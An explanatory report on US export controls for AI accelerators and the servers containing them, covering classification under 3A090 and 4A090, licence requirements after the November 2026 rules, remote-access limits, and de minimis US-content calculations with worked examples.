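# US export rules for AI accelerators built into servers and other products: coverage, diversion and location checks

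## From chip to server: what the rules have to follow

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a California company, are the best known. The United States uses export controls to limit where these chips may go, mainly to keep them out of China. Under these controls, a seller must get a government licence before shipping certain products to certain destinations.

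The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. In the preamble to a rule on advanced chips, BIS (2023) reasoned that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

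Most customers buy a server with eight accelerators inside, a room full of servers, or time on someone else's machines, rather than bare chips. A rule about chips therefore has to work for products that contain them, which are often held by companies that never dealt with the chip designer and have no office in the United States.

### One accelerator's route

An Nvidia B200 bound for a data centre in Malaysia starts as a design in Santa Clara. Nvidia owns no chip factory and pays other firms for every stage of manufacturing, which it calls a "fabless" strategy. Sending the design abroad as data is already an export, because part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines exports to include transmissions out of the United States as well as shipments.

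In Taiwan, the foundry TSMC turns the design into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its wafer makers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. TSMC then joins dies and memory into one package using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) technology. A B200 package holds two large dies and eight stacks of memory. The trade outlet I-Connect007 reported in October 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so even dies made in Arizona had to go there for packaging. Amkor, a US firm, is building a packaging plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028.

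Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo put eight accelerators into one machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. This changes the product's legal classification. Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines which controls apply. The advanced chip falls under 3A090. Boards and computers that contain it fall under 4A090, or under one of several codes ending in ".z", which cover products that BIS classifies elsewhere because of another feature, such as encryption.

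After that come the sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several channels. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders, and others through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, of which there are a great many, mostly small and spread around the world. Suppose that the B200's server takes this last channel:

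| Stage | Place | Who has it | What it is in US export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | California | Nvidia | Technology, exported as data |
| Dies and package | Taiwan | TSMC, working for Nvidia | A chip (3A090) |
| Board and server | Taiwan | Contract manufacturer, then server builder | A board or computer (4A090), or a .z item |
| Wholesale | Singapore | Distributor | Same code as the server; its arrival is a reexport |
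| Resale | Malaysia | Reseller | Same code; a second reexport |
| Use | Malaysia | Data centre operator | Same code; an in-country transfer if the end user or end use changes |

BIS defines a reexport as sending an item within its jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, so even a server that has never been in the United States can be reexported. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Malaysian reseller sells the server to the data centre named from the start, the owner changes, but the sale is not necessarily a transfer in this sense. A sale to a different customer in Malaysia is a transfer. If the server only passes through Singapore on its way to China, the law treats the shipment as a reexport to China.

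Even in lawful trade, the buyer's address is a poor guide to where the chip ends up. In the *Segment Information* note to its fiscal year 2026 accounts, Nvidia sorts revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. It estimates that 76% of the data centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

### How US law reaches a server in Malaysia

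The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS includes anything physically in the United States, even goods in transit, and any item of US origin wherever it is. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is also covered if it contains enough controlled US content. Under the foreign direct product (FDP) rules, it is covered if its maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology.

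US export rules apply to a die made in Taiwan only through one of the routes for foreign-made goods, usually the foreign direct product (FDP) rule for advanced computing. That rule covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and items under the .z paragraphs, whatever their destination.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two. The same server can need a licence for one country but not for another, even though it is under US jurisdiction in both. Jurisdiction only means that someone has to check whether a licence is needed each time the server moves.

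US export controls also still apply when the goods change owner. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". Their account of who is liable is roughly as follows. Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, and ignoring warning signs does not protect them. The reseller is liable for its own actions, even if it is foreign. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself, but the Justice Department handles criminal cases and has to indict and then extradite. BIS also states that complying with a foreign country's export rules does not relieve anyone of the duty to comply with the American ones.

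The duty continues past the first sale because otherwise one sale to a friendly middleman would end the control. But BIS's jurisdiction over a server does not give its officers the right to enter the building that houses it. The agency may carry out checks abroad, but under its own regulation, officials are to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can trace chips through foreign owners without formal cooperation between governments, since tracing would require access to company records and perhaps site visits.

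### Two meanings of tracking

"Tracking" an accelerator can mean legal coverage, where a rule still applies to the chip once it is inside a board, a server or somebody else's product. It can also mean knowing the chip's physical whereabouts.

Legal coverage of a chip and knowledge of its location can each fail without the other. A server that a reseller has secretly sold on to China remains subject to the EAR even while nobody can find it. Rented computing created the opposite problem, in which a chip's location was known but the rules did not cover its use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. On that reading, a company in China could rent accelerators in Malaysia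 that it could not have imported. BIS narrowed the gap in November 2026 with a licence requirement that applies above a certain volume of computing power. It is now disputed how far the 2009 opinion ever protected such arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls the agency's statements about earlier data centre deployments "significant but contestable".

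Official records give little information about where accelerators are. Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the United States, and licence applications list quantities and end users. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records add up shipments over time but do not show what is in a given data centre today. BIS's general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs, but one group of operators, the "Data Center Validated End Users", must keep them and report twice a year.

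*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a cryptographic defence against chip trafficking, says more bluntly that the controls govern only sales and do not verify where chips end up. This overstates the legal gap, because BIS also regulates reexports and transfers after a sale. The claim is more accurate about the evidence, since investigators in the smuggling cases the paper cites reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that the controls depend on verifying end use and detecting diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing either. Both papers favour remedies built into hardware, and a wide gap strengthens the case for those remedies, but the regulations do lack an inventory requirement, which supports the papers' argument.

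### The rules so far

Coverage has grown by amendment, and someone who reads only the latest rule will miss most of it.

- **October 2022:** BIS created the first controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them.
- **October 2023:** BIS replaced a catch-all for other products with named .z paragraphs in nine ECCNs, and applied the controls to more countries.
- **December 2024:** BIS extended the FDP rules to more foreign-made chipmaking machines, including some that meet the technical test through a chip inside them.
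- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records, published guidance on preventing diversion.
- **January 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau.
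- **November 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought in the control on remote access, required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The printed regulations can mislead readers because parts of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in them for 22 months, although BIS never enforced it. The version of part 734 current in August 2026 still contained an FDP rule for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One part remained after the repeal. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing FDP rule, the provision that covers the Taiwanese die. The November rule also changed how the server in the example is treated, because Malaysia is on the new list. The new requirement exempts chips going to companies with a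 US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if someone reports the shipment.

The January 2026 change treats exports and reexports differently. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse an application to send the same chip to China from a third country. When the government licensed a small number of H200s for particular Chinese customers in February 2026, it required that the chips first be inspected in the United States, which exposes them to a 25% import tariff, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. A chip packaged in Taiwan therefore has to be shipped to the United States and then back across the Pacific to China. Nvidia had earned nothing from the licence when it filed the report.

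BIS can also notify a company individually that a licence requirement applies to it, so the published rules do not contain every obligation. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that its H20, a less powerful chip, now needed a licence for China, a requirement that is not in the list above. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". When BIS (2026) announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it meant the same accelerators as before.

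### The order of the work

Part 734 is intended as the first step in working out one's obligations. For an accelerator, it helps to classify the item first, because the advanced computing FDP rule applies only to listed ECCNs and the *de minimis* calculation counts only controlled US content. Anyone who wants to move the server therefore starts with its ECCN and the licence requirements for it. If the product is foreign-made, they then check how much of its value is controlled US content, and after that whether its maker used US technology or equipment.

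In addition to these tests on the product, there are checks on the people involved. The foundry and the packaging company check the chip's designer before the chip leaves the factory. The seller checks the buyer, and after delivery an inspector may visit the data centre to see whether the servers are there. If they are not, investigators and prosecutors take over. The last check uses the chip itself to verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

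## Classifying the item and finding out whether it needs a licence

A server's export code depends on the chips inside it, so classification starts with the chip's datasheet. The exporter calculates two numbers from it, compares them with the thresholds in 3A090 and uses the result to classify the board or server. The exporter considers the destination and customer only after that.

### Measuring the chip

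Training or running an AI model is mostly a matter of multiplying large grids of numbers. A chip does this by repeating one small step, the multiply-accumulate, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) is the rate at which the chip can do this, weighted by the length of the numbers in bits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction notice that reprints the 3A090 entry, gives the formula:

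TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. The 2 in the formula follows a datasheet convention that counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Most datasheet figures therefore already include the doubling, so the exporter only has to multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits.

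TPP uses the advertised speed for dense matrices. Nvidia's datasheets often lead with the speed for "sparse" matrices, which is twice as high because the chip skips entries that are zero. For the H100, the sparse figure is about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the dense figure is 1,979 trillion.

The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

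The area includes all logic dies in the package that are made with non-planar transistors, but not memory dies. BIS added this measure in October 2023 because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, each under the TPP limit.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
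| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The top thresholds are just below the TPP (4,992) and density (about 6) of Nvidia's A100, a data centre chip from 2020.

The paragraph of 3A090 that covers a chip affects which licence exceptions it can use. A data centre chip in paragraph .b may qualify for Notified Advanced Computing, a licence exception that BIS created in 2023, or for a companion exception, but one in paragraph .a qualifies for neither. The rules are looser for gaming chips and others that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. If such a chip's TPP is below 4,800, 3A090 does not apply, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, the chip is in 3A090.a but can use the same exceptions.

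### Three chips worked through

The H100's dense 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion, multiplied by 16, gives almost the same TPP, as expected. In January 2025, BIS set country quotas of 790,000,000 TPP under the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 TPP each, which is close to the H100 figure.

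| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | At most 1,716 | At least 21 | 3A090.a |

The B200's TPP is also 36,000 when calculated from its 4-bit speed of 9,000 trillion operations per second. The area in the table is an upper bound, based on two dies of about 858 square millimetres each, the largest size that standard chipmaking equipment can print. The exact area does not affect the classification, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in 3A090.a.

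The H20 is a much closer case. Nvidia made it for China from the same large die as the H100, with most of the computing capacity switched off. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which paragraph .b.1 would apply. Paragraph .b.2 does not cover it either, but only because the die is so big. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would be at least 3.2 and the chip would need a licence for China under the published rules. An exporter who mistakenly used the sparse speed would get a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, and would classify the H20 under 3A090.b.

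### From the chip to the server

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the 3A090 limits. A server with B200s is in 4A090.a because the B200 is in 3A090.a, and the code is the same whether the server has one B200 or eight.

Products that BIS already classifies elsewhere go into one of nine .z paragraphs instead:

| Code | Type of product |
|---|---|
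| 3A001.z | Certain electronic components |
| 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z | Certain computers and related equipment |
| 5A002.z, 5A004.z, 5A992.z | Hardware with encryption or code-breaking functions |
| 5D002.z, 5D992.z | The corresponding software |

A server that would be 5A992 because of its encryption becomes 5A992.z when it contains a B200. BIS states that a chip excluded from 3A090 because it is a gaming product below 4,800 TPP does not put the computer containing it into 4A090 or a .z paragraph. An exporter therefore cannot classify a server from the server's description alone. Classification also requires the chip's TPP, die area and intended market, and a reseller two sales away from Nvidia depends on others for all three.

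The original rules of October 2022 used a catch-all instead of .z codes. It covered anything else on the control list that met or exceeded the performance limits for chips or computers. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the example of ordinary encryption products under 5A992 and 5D992, which the new China controls also covered if they exceeded the limits in 3A090. Someone who looked up only the 5A992 entry could miss this, because the condition was in another part of the list.

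BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. Another estimated that tens of millions of components, products, programs and documents would be affected, and that each would need analysis or marking. BIS denied that the rules were so hard to follow, but it simplified the chip thresholds and replaced the catch-all with the named paragraphs, which it presented as evidence that it wanted focused controls.

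The named paragraphs make the rule easier to find. A customs broker can see from a code ending in .z that a server contains a controlled chip, and a compliance officer can stop searching after ten entries (the nine and 4A090). But measuring the chip is as technical as before, and a false statement about the chip leads to a false code on the server.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked and placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between the memory and the processor. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that BIS put HBM under a new paragraph, 3A090.c, effective 2 December 2024. BIS made the change in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The limit for memory is two gigabytes per second of bandwidth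 per square millimetre of the stack or package.

An HBM stack sold by itself needs a licence for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. A separate licence exception covers some HBM sales. Once a manufacturer packages the stack with a processor, in a package whose main function is processing, paragraph .c no longer applies and the code depends only on the processor. BIS also excludes the memory limits from the tests for the .z paragraphs.

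As a result, a Chinese chipmaker could not import the H20's 96 gigabytes of HBM stacks on their own without a licence, but the same stacks fell outside 3A090 altogether when attached to the H20's processor, which has a TPP of 2,368.

### What the classification misses

The H20 illustrates most of the weaknesses. Designers can see from a fixed threshold exactly how much to remove, and Nvidia has redesigned products for China more than once. The 2022 version of 3A090 also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS dropped that limit in 2023 and turned to TPP and density, and Nvidia followed with the H20.

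TPP also excludes memory speed. When a model is answering questions, the processor often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from memory, against 3,350 for the standard H100 server module. It is therefore a weak chip for training a large model but a rather good one for running it. In April 2025 the government closed this gap for one company's product through the individual notice to Nvidia, but it did not change 3A090. An exporter working only from the published thresholds would still conclude that the H20 can be exported without a licence.

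The thresholds in 3A090 and 4A090 apply to each chip separately, not to the total in a server. Eight H20s in one server have a combined TPP of 18,944, which is more than an H100's, but the server is still outside 4A090. The performance density threshold makes combining weaker chips more expensive, because the buyer has to pay for large dies with little performance for their size, but it doesn't prevent it. A separate control on supercomputers in D:5 countries and Macau counts the performance of the whole system. It defines a supercomputer by its performance in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. It also applies only if the exporter knows that the chips are going into such a machine.

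The exemption for consumer chips depends on the use the maker intends. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285 and is therefore in 3A090.a. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its die is about 609 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 7.7. That would put the card in 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Nvidia sells it for games, so 3A090 does not apply, however the buyer uses the card.

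The thresholds are still useful. The H100 and the B200 exceed them by a wide margin, and keeping a chip below them means giving up most of its arithmetic performance. But a product's classification code is a poor measure of how useful the product is for AI, and a worse measure of what a buyer can assemble from several hundred units.

### Licence requirements since 19 November 2026

With a code in hand, the exporter can look up the destination. The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had put on 3A090.a chips. These requirements now apply to advanced chips and to the boards and servers that contain them:

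| Where the item is going, or to whom | Is a licence necessary? | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| A country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Macau | Yes | Countries that are also in partner groups A:5 or A:6 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if someone reports the transaction |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, in any country | Yes | A few licence exceptions |
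| A data centre, in any country, that sells such companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of remote computing | Yes | Commercial recommender systems |

D:1 is the list of countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 is the list for missile technology. Several rows can apply to one shipment, and being exempt from one does not exempt it from the others.

BIS picked the five named countries because of the risk of diversion, which it describes in the November 2026 rule as both "higher-than-normal" and "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS put the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which dealt with 3A090.a chips in the 2025 text. Anyone shipping a weaker .b chip to one of the five countries should therefore read the amended paragraph rather than rely on a summary.

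Whether the B200 server on its way to Malaysia needs a licence now depends on who owns the data centre. If the operator is a subsidiary of an American cloud company, the exporter reports the sale and needs no licence for the destination. If the operator is Malaysian-owned, the exporter needs a licence for the same server. The exclusion does not take into account how well either operator guards its servers.

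### Buyers with a parent in China

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany faces a licence requirement because its parent is Chinese. BIS introduced this requirement on 17 November 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign offices. It first placed the requirement in section 744.23, among the controls on end use. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful .a items to section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied.

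BIS answered in writing a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The guidance confirms that the licence requirement had applied throughout, in every country outside the United States. The policy of non-enforcement covered only buyers without a parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners wherever the customer operates, and to consider voluntary disclosure if they sold without a licence during that year.

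The guidance lets "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using and servicing the chips they already have until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS does not define the phrase. An operator that bought servers during the year of uncertainty can therefore keep running them, but it has no test for whether it qualifies and does not know how long the permission will last.

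The headquarters test appeals to the agency because a company can open a Singapore office in a week, but moving its real headquarters is much harder. However, a seller has to establish who the customer's parent company is, mostly from documents the customer supplies, and the ownership of both servers and companies can change.

BIS presumes that it will refuse these applications. There is no minimum quantity, so the requirement starts with the first chip.

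### China and the case-by-case policy

BIS also presumes refusal for most shipments to China itself. In January 2026 it made an exception for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, at 15,832 TPP, but faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit seems to have been set to include it. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

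The memory limit has no equivalent for processors in 3A090. By adding it, BIS has in effect accepted that TPP alone does not describe an AI chip, though it uses the limit only to decide how to review an application.

To get the easier review, the applicant has to certify a good deal:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
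- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the TPP already shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and such users will not get remote access to them.
- The Chinese recipient screens its own customers and has described its physical security.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves.

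The applicant must also list any intended remote users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have a parent company there. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass on models trained on the chips to users who are not on the licence without BIS's agreement.

The 50% cap rules out chips designed only for China, which the chip thresholds cannot do. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it can send at most 50,000 to China. A new China-only chip like the H20 would have no American shipments, so Nvidia could not send any to China under the cap, whatever the chip's specifications.

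The laboratory is a limited safeguard. It may test a sample from each batch, and it checks the chips' performance to confirm that they are H200s. It has no role after the chips land. For what happens in the Chinese data centre, BIS relies on procedures that the recipient describes to the exporter, who passes the description on to BIS. However, BIS promises to check the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate".

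BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and designed the conditions to keep China from overtaking the United States in computing capability or supply. It expected about 100 more applications a year. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports a heated argument in industry, the executive branch and Congress over whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that sales are practically impossible. Nvidia had earned no revenue from its first licences when it filed its annual report, which fits the view that the conditions are too strict, but it filed only weeks after the policy began.

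In what looks like an accident of the rules, BIS reviews a Chinese cloud company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but presumes denial if the company wants the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia, even though an American official could probably visit the Malaysian site more easily.

### Selling computing power to Chinese companies

The newest requirement, in section 744.24, covers computing provided to companies that never take possession of a chip. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

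"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator exceeds the threshold when it provides its 758th chip, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. With B200s, it exceeds the threshold at the 334th chip, or 42 servers. The single B200 server in the Malaysian example has a TPP of 288,000, which is 2.4% of the threshold.

BIS regulates the hardware according to its end use, so it did not have to declare that renting out computing is an export. The rule can also apply to servers already installed in a data centre. When an operator starts selling Chinese companies more computing than the threshold, the end use changes, and that counts as an in-country transfer even if the servers have not moved. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if that person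 took no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the requirement, because the rule removes *de minimis* relief for this use.

Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the licence requirement, because the threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a unit. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Johor and another 400 in Singapore. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP. Together they provide 12,665,600, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked.

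BIS's preamble refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, which leaves unclear whether customers count separately or together. A cautious operator will therefore add up the computing it provides to all customers with parents in D:5 or Macau. Because TPP is a rate, the threshold takes no account of how long the chips are used. A customer can use 757 H100s for a year and stay under it, but using 758 for an afternoon appears to exceed it. The threshold also applies to each data centre or linked group, so one customer's rentals from unconnected operators do not seem to count together.

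A customer can do serious work while staying below the threshold. If 757 H100s run for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of the usual outside estimates for training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. A company that wanted to train a much larger model quickly would need a licence or would have to rent from several providers.

The list of covered products also has a gap, because it leaves out the H20. According to Morrison Foerster, the list consists of 3A090 other than stand-alone HBM, 4A090, the related .z items and the associated software and technology. It would take 5,068 H20s to reach 12,000,000 TPP, and a data centre that size would be valuable for running models.

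BIS reviews applications for remote computing case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of a Chinese subsidiary that wants to own the machines. The subsidiary needs a licence for its first chip and should expect a refusal, but it can rent 757 H100s in a nearby data centre without a licence. The two controls differ in this way even though BIS calls the control on remote computing "a logical extension of existing controls". There is a reasonable case for the difference, since an operator can cut off a tenant but cannot easily take back a server, although the tenant could copy out a trained model first.

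### The argument over the November rule

BIS argues that companies from countries of concern could use rented chips to train and run advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exemption presumably matters a lot to Chinese retail and video companies with customers abroad. It also requires the data centre to know what its tenants are computing, which a cloud operator does not ordinarily see.

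McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as ending the remote-access loophole. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The host countries have more to lose. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore is assessing the effects and that the crackdown could end the data centre boom in South-East Asia. That is a prediction made the day after the announcement. The effect will depend on how many of the region's customers have Chinese parent companies and how fast BIS handles licences for local operators. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the export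 control system.

Companies will be asking BIS staff what "linked" and "indirect access" mean in the rule, but those staff did not draft it. BIS's press release describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

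Morrison Foerster expects industry to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and advises companies to raise both in their comments to BIS. The agency may act before considering those comments, as it did in 2022. In response to complaints that it had moved too quickly then, BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. That reasoning applies only partly to rented computing, because a customer can't stockpile server hours but can rush to finish training a model.

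The November rule took effect on the day of publication, with a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already selling more than the threshold to Chinese companies must have a licence within 90 days, by 17 February, to keep doing so, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS therefore has 29 days after comments close to change the threshold before those operators' deadline.

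## Testing a foreign-made product by its US content

An accelerator of US origin is always subject to the EAR. A server assembled in Taiwan or a hospital scanner built in Germany is a foreign product, and one way it can come under US law is through the American parts inside it. The *de minimis* rule limits how much of the product's value those parts can make up before that happens. BIS puts the limits in section 734.4 and explains the calculation in Supplement No. 2 to part 734:

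US content (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

The limit on US content is 25% for most destinations, including China. It is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain countries that the United States embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. A product exactly at the limit stays outside the EAR under this test.

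### Which parts count

BIS treats a US part as "incorporated" into foreign equipment if the equipment cannot function without it, sellers customarily include it, and it is shipped with the equipment. An accelerator card that reconstructs images in a scanner normally meets all three conditions. A spare card in the same crate fails the first because the scanner works without it. The spare therefore counts as a separate US item, and the shipper needs any licence that a card shipped alone would need.

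An incorporated part counts only if it is also "controlled" for the product's destination country. The maker finds the ECCN of each US part and checks whether the part, in the form in which the maker received it, would need a licence to go to that country. Parts that could go without a licence, or under licence exception GBS, count as zero. Parts that could go under any other exception still count, because BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) define controlled content as items that need either a licence or a licence exception. A data centre chip in 3A090.b therefore counts even if it could go under the Notified Advanced Computing exception.

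Whether a US-origin part counts toward a product's US content depends on where the product is going. Since 19 November 2026, a US-origin B200 counts in a product going to Malaysia but not in one going to Germany. The H20 does not count for China under the published thresholds because it is outside 3A090. For some sanctioned countries, even EAR99 parts count, which are parts subject to the EAR but not on the control list.

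When makers identify controlled content, they are not supposed to use part 744, which controls particular uses and users. An accelerator that would need a licence only because of the buyer's business therefore does not count as controlled content. The new Malaysian requirement is awkward because it depends on the country but exempts buyers with a US parent. Supplement No. 2 refers only to the country of destination, so a cautious maker will count the accelerator for every Malaysian buyer.

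### Two worked examples

The prices here are illustrative, and both examples assume that the accelerators are of US origin and that no other part counts.

A foreign-made server sells for $320,000 and contains eight accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $240,000 in total. Its US content is 240,000 ÷ 320,000 = 75%. A foreign-made imaging machine sells for $150,000 and contains one of the same accelerators, so its US content is 30,000 ÷ 150,000 = 20%.

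| Destination | Does the accelerator count? | Server | Imaging machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | 75%, subject to the EAR | 20%, not subject |
| Malaysia | Yes | 75%, subject | 20%, not subject |
| Germany | No | 0%, not subject | 0%, not subject |
| Iran | Yes | 75%, subject | 20%, subject |

The server would have to sell for $960,000 before its accelerators fell to 25% of the price, so no ordinary discount or markup would change the result. The imaging machine is much closer to the limit. It would be subject to the EAR if shipped to China at any price below $120,000. For example, cutting the price to $115,000 for a Chinese hospital would raise the US content to 26%.

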